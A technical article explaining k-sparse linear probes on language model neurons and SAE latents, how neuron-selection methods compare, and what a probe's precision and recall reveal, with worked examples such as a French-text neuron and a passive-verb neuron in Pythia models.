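# Sparse probing of language model activations: k-sparse linear probes and what their precision and recall show

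## Sparse probes, precision and recall

A sparse probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to find the few that show whether the text has some property. The property, or concept, can be anything people can label, such as whether the text is in French, the word is a verb, or the token starts with the letter S. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed the method and used it to look for more than 100 concepts in seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

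The usual score for such a probe is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the probe finds. A neuron can score well on one and badly on the other, and low precision indicates something different about the neuron than low recall does.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

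A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. In a transformer, the dominant design, every token has a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Attention modules move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the standard form of one layer, leaving out some rescaling steps:

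$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Inside the MLP there are two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$a = \sigma(W_1 h' + b_1), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\, a + b_2$$

The matrices $W_1, W_2$ and the offsets $b_1, b_2$ are learned during training. The function $\sigma$ applies to each entry separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The vector $a$ usually has many more entries than the residual stream, and each entry is one neuron. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally at one layer for one token. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation there is high.

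Many recent models, including Llama 3, have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is a product $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$ of two terms computed separately from the layer's input. This activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore treat every gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

### Why a single neuron might mean something

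Nothing in the architecture makes the individual entries of the residual stream meaningful. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that this is because every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. If an engineer rotated the whole stream and built the opposite rotation into all those matrices, every entry would change but the model would behave identically.

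The same trick fails on MLP neurons. If two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about $(1.41, 0)$. ReLU leaves that pair unchanged, so rotating back returns $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. A nonlinearity applied to each entry separately therefore treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

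In trained models, however, some entries of the residual stream take extremely large values. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and his co-authors ruled out normalisation and rounding as causes, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because its author found no such effect after training with plain stochastic gradient descent.

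There is also direct evidence that the neuron axes matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that are enough to make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). The sets of MLP neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of entries from the MLP's output, which is only one matrix multiplication later. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference.

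### From a dense probe to a k-sparse probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects tokens with labels, $z = 1$ where the concept is present and $z = 0$ where it is absent, runs the text through the language model, and records the activation vector $a$ at one layer. The language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe is then a logistic regression on these vectors:

$$p(z = 1 \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

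Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the logistic loss over the labelled examples,

$$-\sum_j \big[\, z_j \log p_j + (1 - z_j)\log(1 - p_j)\,\big]$$

and the probe calls a token positive when $p$ exceeds a threshold, by default one half. A dense probe may give every neuron a weight. A k-sparse probe has one further constraint, $\lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$, where $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. Finding the best $k$ neurons is a hard search problem in its own right.

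With $k = 1$ the classifier becomes very simple. Only one weight $w_i$ is left, and if it is positive, the probe says yes exactly when

$$a_i > -\,b / w_i$$

A 1-sparse probe is a threshold on the activation of one neuron, and it succeeds only if that neuron's activation is reliably higher when the concept is present. A dense probe can succeed without any such neuron by adding up weak signals from thousands of neurons. Its success shows that the layer contains the information in a linear form, but not which neurons carry it. If the dense probe does well and the best single neuron does badly, the concept is spread over at least several neurons, and raising $k$ step by step indicates roughly how many.

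Gurnee and colleagues also stress that a sparse probe, with only a handful of weights, has little room to memorise accidental patterns in its training data. Like other probes, though, it detects correlation. Determining whether the model uses the neuron when it predicts text takes an intervention, such as fixing the neuron at zero and measuring how the predictions change.

### Superposition and polysemantic units

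A privileged basis allows a neuron to represent a single concept but does not guarantee that it will. A model may have to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and representing them along overlapping directions is called superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in tiny networks trained to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because one concept's presence slightly changes the readings for its neighbours, but rare concepts seldom occur together, so the interference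 stays low.

If a layer responds to far more concepts than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to several. A neuron that responds to unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Barez and colleagues define polysemantic neurons more strictly. The neuron's activation must be high for two distinct concepts, and intervening on that activation must change behaviour connected with both. A probe can test only the first condition.

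How polysemantic a neuron looks also depends on how strongly it activates. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how distinctive each unit's activating texts are. Neurons did about as well as the learned units that researchers build to replace them at the very highest activations, but clearly worse across the whole range. A high activation threshold can therefore pick out a single concept from a neuron that responds to several concepts at lower activations, but it misses true cases that activate the neuron more weakly.

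Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write its encoder and decoder as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

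The vector $a$ can be any activation vector, including the residual stream. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, which is zero on most tokens and active on a few, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes. Training rewards a reconstruction $\hat a$ close to $a$, and either penalises latent activity or limits how many latents may be active. The average number of active latents per token is the SAE's L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Researchers hope that each latent will match one concept, but Chanin and colleagues found that a general latent can fail to activate where a more specific latent contributes the general latent's direction instead. They call this failure absorption.

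A k-sparse probe works on latents as it does on neurons, with $f$ in place of $a$, so "unit" can mean either. Among the tens of thousands of latents in a large dictionary, some will fit a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose core components were frozen at their random initial values. On tasks such as identifying a language, a profession or the topic of a news item, the best single latent of these SAEs classified text about as accurately as the best latent of a fully trained one. A good probe score is therefore a reason to examine a unit more closely, but only weak evidence that the SAE has learned anything.

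### Four outcomes and three scores

On test examples that played no part in training, every decision of a probe has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct yes and a false positive (FP) a wrong yes; a true negative (TN) is a correct no and a false negative (FN) a wrong no. From the counts follow

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

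$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and lies closer to the smaller of the two. Its calculation does not include true negatives. This makes it suitable for rare concepts, where a probe that always predicted "absent" would be correct on nearly every example but never detect the concept. Gurnee and colleagues chose F1 as their main score because the positive examples matter more than the negative ones.

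But F1 hides which of the two quantities is low. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 tokens with the concept, and that two probes give these results:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 500 | 950 |
| False positives | 26 | 950 |
| False negatives | 500 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

Probe A detects half of the positive cases, with almost no false positives. Probe B detects nearly all of them, but half of its positive predictions are wrong. The two probes have similar F1 scores, even though they probably use very different units, so ranking units by F1 alone would hide this difference.

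Exchanging precision and recall leaves F1 unchanged, so an F1 score alone can't show which of the two is higher. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), a paper on the evaluation of search engines, contains a very small example. One search returns two documents, including the only relevant one. Another returns a single relevant document and misses the only other relevant one. Both have an F1 of 2/3, although the first has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, and the second has the reverse.

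Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of positive examples in the data. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) proves a lower bound on precision for a given recall and prevalence. On a dataset where half the examples are positive, a recall of 0.95 forces precision to be at least 0.487. Probe B's precision of 0.50 would be worthless on such a dataset because it is barely above that minimum.

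A unit's precision measures its selectivity, or how often the concept is present when the unit is active, and its recall measures its coverage, or how often the unit is active when the concept is present. Earlier work on probes used "selectivity" differently. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can learn such a control task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Their measure describes how much a type of probe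 can memorise. It does not count false positives, so a probe with high selectivity in their sense can still have low precision.

### Reading the two numbers

Gurnee and colleagues interpret high recall with low precision as a sign that the unit represents something broader than the labelled concept, or that it is polysemantic. They interpret high precision with low recall as a sign that the unit represents something narrower, such as French nouns when the labels mark all French text.

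The logic is easiest to follow with sets. Let $C$ be the tokens in the dataset that have the concept, and $U$ the tokens on which the unit passes the probe's cut-off. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|U \cap C|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap C|}{|C|}$$

If $U$ contains all of $C$ and more, recall is 1 and precision is below 1, and the reverse is true if $U$ covers only part of $C$ and nothing else.

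Precision and recall don't fully identify what a neuron represents. A neuron that fires on all Romance languages and one that fires on French and chemical formulas could give a French probe the same precision and recall, though only the first has a coherent broader meaning. Telling them apart requires checking whether the false positives belong together. Low recall may mean that the cut-off is too strict, or that the concept is divided among several units and the probe can use only one.

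Even high precision and high recall describe only the examples in the probing dataset. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, and the best neurons reached a mean AUROC of 0.988, where AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. They then found the passage in a large web corpus that activated each chosen neuron most strongly. That passage contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases. For transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, the figure was 75.6%. The neurons had separated the phrases from the negatives in the dataset, but they responded more strongly to other text that the dataset did not include.

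Gurnee and colleagues worded their proposal cautiously, and it is best treated as a hypothesis that can be tested by examining errors. If a unit with low precision represents a broader concept, its false positives should be recognisably related. If it is polysemantic, they should fall into unrelated groups. If a unit with low recall represents a narrower concept, the cases it misses should have something in common, as verbs would for a neuron that detects French nouns. Misses with no such pattern would be evidence against the narrower-concept interpretation.

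## How a k-sparse probe is trained: six ways to choose the neurons

Once the neurons are chosen, training a k-sparse probe is ordinary logistic regression and takes a fraction of a second. Choosing them is harder, because one MLP layer can contain more than 16,000 neurons and the probe may use only a few. In their 2023 experiment on the seven Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues described six methods for choosing neurons and compared five.

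### From labelled text to a score

They assembled ten collections of labelled text and turned every category into a yes-or-no question, such as "is this passage in Swedish?". Some labels came with the data, such as the language of each document in the European Parliament's proceedings. Simple pattern matching supplied others, such as whether a token contains a digit. For facts about people, the team took names from the database Wikidata and searched for them in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They used only the activations on the surname, because first names often reveal a person's gender.

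The negative examples need as much care as the positive ones. Suppose the concept is "politician". If every example is a person's name, a neuron that responds to anything political will look like a politician neuron. If the negatives are random tokens, so will a neuron that responds to any person's name, since few random tokens are names. Gurnee and colleagues chose negatives to suit each concept. For verb tense, they used only other verbs. For the numerators of LaTeX fractions, half the negatives were denominators and half random tokens.

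Some concepts, such as the language of a text, apply to a whole passage. A neuron for French might fire on every French token or only on some of them, and nobody knows in advance which. For languages, programming languages and document sources, the team therefore averaged each neuron's activation over the passage and gave the probe one vector per passage. For source code, they left out the first 50 tokens, which often contain a licence notice. After averaging, the probe can't distinguish a neuron that fires only on French nouns from a neuron for French in general, because both have a higher average in French text.

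To save computing time, the team then kept only the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, for each combination of model, layer and concept. This filter removed half of the 2,048 neurons in each layer of the smallest Pythia model, and 15 out of every 16 in the largest.

A selection method then picked k of the remaining neurons, with k from 1 to 8 in the comparison of methods. The team discarded any weights the method had used to choose the neurons and trained a new logistic regression on those k neurons, with class weights that balanced positives and negatives. They then measured F1 on held-out examples.

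### Why the best set is hard to find

When k = 1, we can train one probe per neuron and keep the best, but trying every set of neurons quickly becomes impractical as k grows. A layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 134 million pairs and about $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ sets of eight. Even after the filter, about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ sets of eight remain.

An algorithm might find the best k neurons without checking every possible set, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case, and there probably isn't one. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) describes the problem as NP-hard, which means that a fast general solution would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which decades of work have found none.

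Set cover, one member of that family, shows why the problem is hard. The input is a list of sets, and the question is whether some k of them together contain every element. We can turn this into a probing problem by making each element a positive example and each set a neuron, with activation 1 on the elements in the set and 0 on the others. We also add one negative example on which every neuron is 0. To reject that example, the probe must have a negative offset $b$, so it can accept a positive example only if at least one chosen neuron is active on it. A k-sparse probe without errors therefore exists exactly when k of the sets cover all the elements, and a fast method that always found the best probe would also solve set cover quickly.

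The difficulty is that a neuron's value depends on which other neurons are in the set. Take twelve tokens: three French nouns (n1, n2, n3), three French verbs (v1, v2, v3) and six English words. The concept is French. Four neurons each have activation 1 on the tokens listed here and 0 on everything else:

| Neuron | Active on | Precision | Recall | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | n1, n2, v1, v2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
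| B | n1, n2, v1, v3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C | n1, n2, n3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D | v1, v2, v3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A and B are the two best single neurons. Together they miss n3, so their recall is 5/6 and their F1 is 0.91. C and D are the two worst, but together they cover all six French tokens and reach an F1 of 1. Every other pair misses one token. A greedy search, which takes the best single neuron and then adds whichever neuron helps most, also fails here, because it starts with A or B and still misses a token whichever neuron it adds second.

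### Scoring neurons one at a time

Three of the methods give every neuron its own score and take the k highest.

The first is the difference between class means. If $P$ is the set of positive examples, $N$ the set of negative ones and $a_{ij}$ the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$, the score is

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}\right|$$

Gurnee and colleagues describe the score as an absolute difference, although the formula in their appendix lacks the absolute value. The absolute value matters for neurons that are less active when the concept is present. A probe can use these neurons by giving them a negative weight, but a signed score would rank them last.

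The F-statistic also compares the class means, but takes into account how much activations vary within each class. With two classes and $n$ examples it is

$$F_j = \frac{\text{variation between the classes}}{\text{variation within the classes}/(n-2)}$$

where both variations are sums of squared distances, from the overall mean to the class means and from each class mean to its own examples. A neuron with large but erratic activations can have a high mean difference and a low F-statistic.

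Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(a_j; z) = \sum_{z} \int p(a_j, z)\, \log \frac{p(a_j, z)}{p(a_j)\,p(z)}\, da_j$$

Activations are continuous, so the team had to estimate the probabilities, using a method based on how close each example lies to its neighbours. Mutual information can detect neurons that the other two scores miss, such as one that takes middling values when the concept is present and very high or very low values otherwise. A linear probe can't make much use of such a neuron, though, because it can place only one threshold on it.

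In the French example, all three scores rank A and B above C and D, although C and D are the better pair. A and B each have a mean difference of 0.67, an F-statistic of 10 and a mutual information of 0.46 bits, compared with 0.50, 5 and 0.31 bits for C and D. Scoring neurons separately cannot show that A and B are largely redundant.

### Weighing neurons together

The other three methods train a classifier on many neurons at once. Ranking neurons by the weights of such a classifier is older than sparse probing. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues called their version Linguistic Correlation Analysis in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They checked the neurons it selected by disabling (ablating) them in a translation model and a language model.

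Gurnee and colleagues' version trains a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\ (\text{logistic loss}) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The L1 penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, and the method selects the neurons with the largest absolute weights. This classifier can find the right pair, C and D, in the French example. Only C is active on n3, so C must have a weight. D then accounts for all three verbs with one more weight, which adds less to the penalty than using A and B. If the classifier must separate all twelve tokens by a fixed margin with the smallest L1 penalty, A and B get zero weight.

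Adaptive thresholding repeats this step. It trains a classifier on a large set of neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, trains again on the smaller set, and continues down to k = 1. The penalty is a mixture of L1 and L2, where L2 is the sum of squared weights. Retraining matters because removing neurons changes the weights of those that remain. For example, a neuron may have a small weight only because the classifier splits the weight between it and a near-duplicate. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to study the effect of model size, going from 256 neurons down to one, because a single run produces a probe for each k along the way.

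Optimal sparse probing tries to solve the original problem exactly. It uses the algorithm of Bertsimas and colleagues, and Bertsimas is also an author of the sparse probing paper. The classifier is a support vector machine with a limit on the number of non-zero weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot a_i + b)\big) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$$

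Here $y_i$ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1, and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the L2 penalty stronger.

The algorithm separates the choice of neurons from the choice of weights. Let $s$ be a list of zeros and ones that marks the selected neurons, and let $c(s)$ be the lowest loss that any weights on those neurons can achieve. Computing $c(s)$ for one selection is an ordinary, fast training run. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that $c$ becomes a convex function if the entries of $s$ may also take values between 0 and 1. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so for any other selection $s'$

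$$c(s') \ge c(s) + \nabla c(s) \cdot (s' - s)$$

One training run therefore gives a lower bound, called a cutting plane, on the loss of every possible selection. The algorithm trains on a first selection and records its bound. An integer-programming solver then finds the selection with the lowest loss that the bounds so far allow, and training on that selection adds another bound. These two steps repeat. The lowest loss the bounds allow is never above the true optimum, so when it reaches the loss of the best selection found so far, no other selection can be better and the search ends.

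The gradient also explains why this search can succeed where separate scores fail. Its entry for neuron $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, a_{ij}\Big)^2$$

where $\alpha_i$ is zero for every example that the current probe already classifies correctly with room to spare. The entry is large when a neuron is active on the examples that still cause trouble. With A and B selected, n3 is still misclassified, and C is the only neuron active on it.

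Bertsimas and colleagues compared their exact method with the L1 penalty on artificial data. Given enough examples, the exact method found all the relevant inputs and no others. The L1 penalty also found all of them, but it still included irrelevant ones however many examples were used. That weakness matters less in probing, where the researcher keeps only the k largest weights.

### How the methods compare

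Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for every model, concept and layer. For each model and concept they took the F1 of the best layer, and then averaged the results. These are some of their figures, with the average running time:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
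| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.897 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The comparison does not include adaptive thresholding, so it does not show whether that method's repeated retraining selects better neurons than a single L1 fit.

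The paper states that the top methods are always within 1% of each other. This is true of the best two at each k, which are never more than half a point apart. Across all five methods, the spread is 1.4 points at k = 1, 1.0 at k = 2 and 2.0 at k = 8. These gaps are still small, and the simplest method, mean difference, is never more than 1.6 points behind the best.

L1 weights give the worst result of the five at k = 1 and the best at k = 8. Similarly, the L1 classifier in the French example favours C and D, which are the right pair but the wrong choice when only one neuron is allowed. A neuron can have a large weight because it complements others, which doesn't help when the probe uses that neuron alone.

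The comparison includes only F1, so we can't tell whether extra neurons mainly improve precision or recall. In the French example, precision is already perfect, so a second neuron can only improve recall. With polysemantic neurons, the gain could come from precision if two neurons respond to the same concept but have different false positives.

The "optimal" method does not always perform best, partly because its search was so slow that the team gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, while the other methods chose from 1,024. In the French example, a filter that kept the top two neurons by mean difference would leave only A and B, and an exact search would then correctly return them as the best pair available. The team also limited each search to 60 seconds. They write that searches often reached this limit, especially for larger k, which is consistent with the average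 of 53 seconds. A search that runs out of time returns the best set it has found, without proof that it is optimal.

Even a completed proof shows only that a set of neurons is optimal for the hinge loss plus the L2 penalty on the training data. The scores in the comparison are F1 scores on other data, measured after the team retrained the weights with logistic regression. The team also notes that the search often needs a fairly strong L2 penalty to finish quickly, and a stronger penalty can change which set is optimal.

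Reporting only the best layer makes sense for finding a concept, because many concepts are easy to detect in some layers and not in others. But it raises the scores, because the highest of several noisy held-out results is on average too high, and the Pythia models have between 6 and 32 layers to pick from. The scores give little idea of how well a method would do at a layer chosen in advance.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters, adaptive thresholding to cover a wide range of k, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee is worth the computing time. They also suggest using a fast method to find promising layers and neurons, then optimal sparse probing to check and improve the result.

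### A good classifier can hide a poor ranking

Before sparse probing, researchers usually judged a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on the top k and measuring its accuracy. Often the same classifier had produced the ranking. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) objected that high accuracy may mean either that the ranking is good or that the classifier is strong enough to do well with almost any neurons.

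They tested this by pairing each ranking with different classifiers. The data covered 13 grammatical attributes, such as number and tense, in nine languages. The main model was multilingual BERT, and their "neurons" are the 768 entries of its vector for each word, rather than MLP neurons. One ranking came from the weights of a linear classifier, as in the work of Dalvi and colleagues. Another came from a classifier that assumes each entry follows a Gaussian distribution and adds entries greedily. The third used the difference between class means, which requires no classifier. They tried each ranking with both classifiers, in its original order and in reverse, and added a random order for comparison.

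In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, proper rankings beat the random order, which beat reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the others, one of the two classifiers did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with a proper one. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was the stronger of the two. Control tasks of the kind that Hewitt and Liang introduced showed that it was memorising individual words, which may explain its advantage. In other cases the entries did not follow a Gaussian distribution, and the Gaussian classifier was less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

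Exchanging the rankings also showed that a classifier can be more accurate with another classifier's ranking than with its own. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking for small sets, but with its own ranking for larger ones. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that greedy selection is one reason. It tries every entry when choosing the first, but examines a smaller share of the possible sets as the set grows.

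Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as an answer to this objection. When the search finishes, it proves that no other set of k neurons among the 50 candidates gives a better probe. If that probe is still poor, the ranking is not at fault, and no k of those candidates support a good linear classifier of that kind. This conclusion doesn't apply to searches that ran out of time or to neurons outside the 50 candidates.

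All the methods, including random choice, end with the same kind of logistic regression, so the differences between rows come from the choice of neurons, with or without a proof of optimality. The comparison does not show whether a different type of classifier would favour different neurons, as happened when Antverg and Belinkov changed classifiers.

The exact method also returns only one set, even when several others score almost equally well. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe can overlook important neurons when others carry the same information in the dataset. They recommend removing the selected neurons and probing again. The best set for a probe may also differ from the set the model relies on. Antverg and Belinkov altered the top entries of each ranking and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The top entries of the mean-difference ranking affected predictions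 more than those of the other two rankings, although the mean-difference ranking was not the best for probing.

### What random baselines measure

Eight random neurons reach an F1 of 0.755, which seems high given that a probe that always predicts "present" has an F1 of 0.33 when a fifth of the examples are positive, as in the part-of-speech data. One reason for the high score is that many neurons correlate weakly with any common property of text. Taking the best layer also raises the random baseline's score. The random neurons also probably came from the 1,024 with the largest mean differences, since the team describe the filter as a step in all their experiments.

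The advantage of careful selection over random choice shrinks as k grows. Mean difference beats random choice by 25.9 points at k = 1 and by 13.5 at k = 8. A high F1 is therefore better evidence of specialised neurons at k = 1 than at k = 8, where a fairly ordinary set of neurons can do well.

Random projection, by contrast, tests whether the neuron axes are special at all. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by a random matrix to get k numbers, each a mixture of all the neurons in the layer, and trained a classifier on those. In a stricter version, they replaced all the neurons of a layer with an equal number of random mixtures and selected the best mixtures by mean difference, just as they did with neurons, so that neither group benefited more from selection. They ran this test on two-word phrases in early layers of Pythia 1B, with five random matrices. The best neurons beat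 the best mixtures, which supports the view that the neuron axes are meaningful.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a similar baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) replaced the weights of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B with random ones, adjusting the activation threshold to keep L0 the same. Probes on five latents had an accuracy of 0.858 with the trained SAE and 0.744 with the random one. Chanin warns that a casual reader could take the lower score as a sign of a weak but meaningful SAE. Chanin also shuffled the trained SAE's decoder directions and left its encoder unchanged. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.857, because a probe on latents never uses the decoder.

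### Selection rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies k-sparse probes mostly to SAE latents and uses the fast methods. SAEBench (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, scores each latent separately for how informative it is about the label, then trains a logistic regression on the top k, usually with k of 1, 2 or 5. A newer variant, sae-probes, uses 113 tasks instead of the original five. It trains its logistic regression with an L1 penalty and sets the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which tests several strengths on held-out parts of the training data.

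The change made the results more stable. Chanin ran both tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. At k = 1, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.009 for the original test and 0.001 for sae-probes. He calculates that a difference between two SAEs, each tested once, is reliable only if it is at least 3.5 points on the original test or 0.4 points on sae-probes. The variant changed both the number of tasks and how the probe is trained, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

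In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used the same 113 tasks to evaluate a new way of learning dictionaries, with probes on the one or five most discriminative latents. On Pythia 160M, the seven dictionary methods they compared had average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.73 with one latent, and between 0.74 and 0.80 with five. Using five latents instead of one raised each method's average by 0.05 to 0.08, which is at least as large as the difference between most of the methods. A comparison of two SAEs therefore has to use the same k. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so these averages do not give the precision or recall of any particular probe.

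## Three single neurons: French text, passive verbs and verbs

When k = 1, a sparse probe selects a single neuron, which researchers can then study in far more detail than a score provides. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons in several Pythia models. One neuron closely matches its concept, French text. Probing for passive verbs turned up a neuron with high recall but low precision, while probing for verbs turned up one with high precision but low recall.

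### A neuron for French text

The French probe used activations averaged over each passage, so it could have picked out a neuron that responds only to French nouns. To check, the team recorded the neuron's activation on every token and compared the values inside and outside French text. The neuron was active on French tokens in general and on few others.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token in different contexts. In Pythia 1B, for example, neuron L6.N3108 (number 3,108 in layer 6) is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use it. They suggest that such neurons help the model disambiguate tokens. A French neuron could do this for "pour", which is a verb in English but means "for" in French.

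The French neuron also fires on French names and other tokens strongly connected to France when they appear in text in other languages. These would be false positives in a token-by-token count, but they would hardly affect the probe's own precision, because a few names make little difference to an average over a passage of up to 512 tokens. By contrast, many neurons for programming languages miss some of the text in their category, because they are inactive in comments, which programmers write in ordinary language.

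Gurnee and colleagues believe these neurons are monosemantic, but stress that this is extremely hard to prove. For the French neuron, someone would have to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for exceptions. If the neuron also responded to a second concept that was rare enough, this would not show up in a random sample or a summary statistic.

The team then tested whether the model uses the neuron. They fixed its activation at zero on every token, which researchers call zero ablation, and measured the change in the model's loss:

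$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. In Pythia 70M, which has 12,288 neurons, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left the loss on other languages almost unchanged. The increase on French is more informative than the small effect on other languages, where the neuron's activation is usually close to zero anyway and fixing it at zero changes little.

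In Pythia 6.9B, which has 524,288 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A larger model may spread the same information over more neurons, so each matters less. But the paper does not state that this figure is for French, and its gallery of context neurons from the 6.9B model shows neurons that identify a document's source rather than its language, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable.

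### Passive verbs: high recall, low precision

In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs, such as "written" in "the letter was written by Ann", selected neuron L8.N8915. The neuron fires on all the passive verbs, although training with balanced class weights may account for some of the probe's high recall. The remaining question was what else made the neuron fire.

On closer analysis, the team found two kinds of additional token. Some were adpositions next to the verb, such as "by" in the example. Others were past participles in adnominal clauses, which modify a noun, as in "the letter written by Ann".

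These tokens are clearly related to passive verbs, which suggests that the neuron represents a broader concept rather than being polysemantic. In "the letter written by Ann", the participle has a passive meaning, although there is no "was". If the labels counted such participles as passive verbs, the neuron's precision would rise. The adpositions are harder to explain this way. Perhaps the neuron represents the passive construction as a whole, or some of its response to the verb carries over to the neighbouring word. We cannot tell from the team's description which explanation is right.

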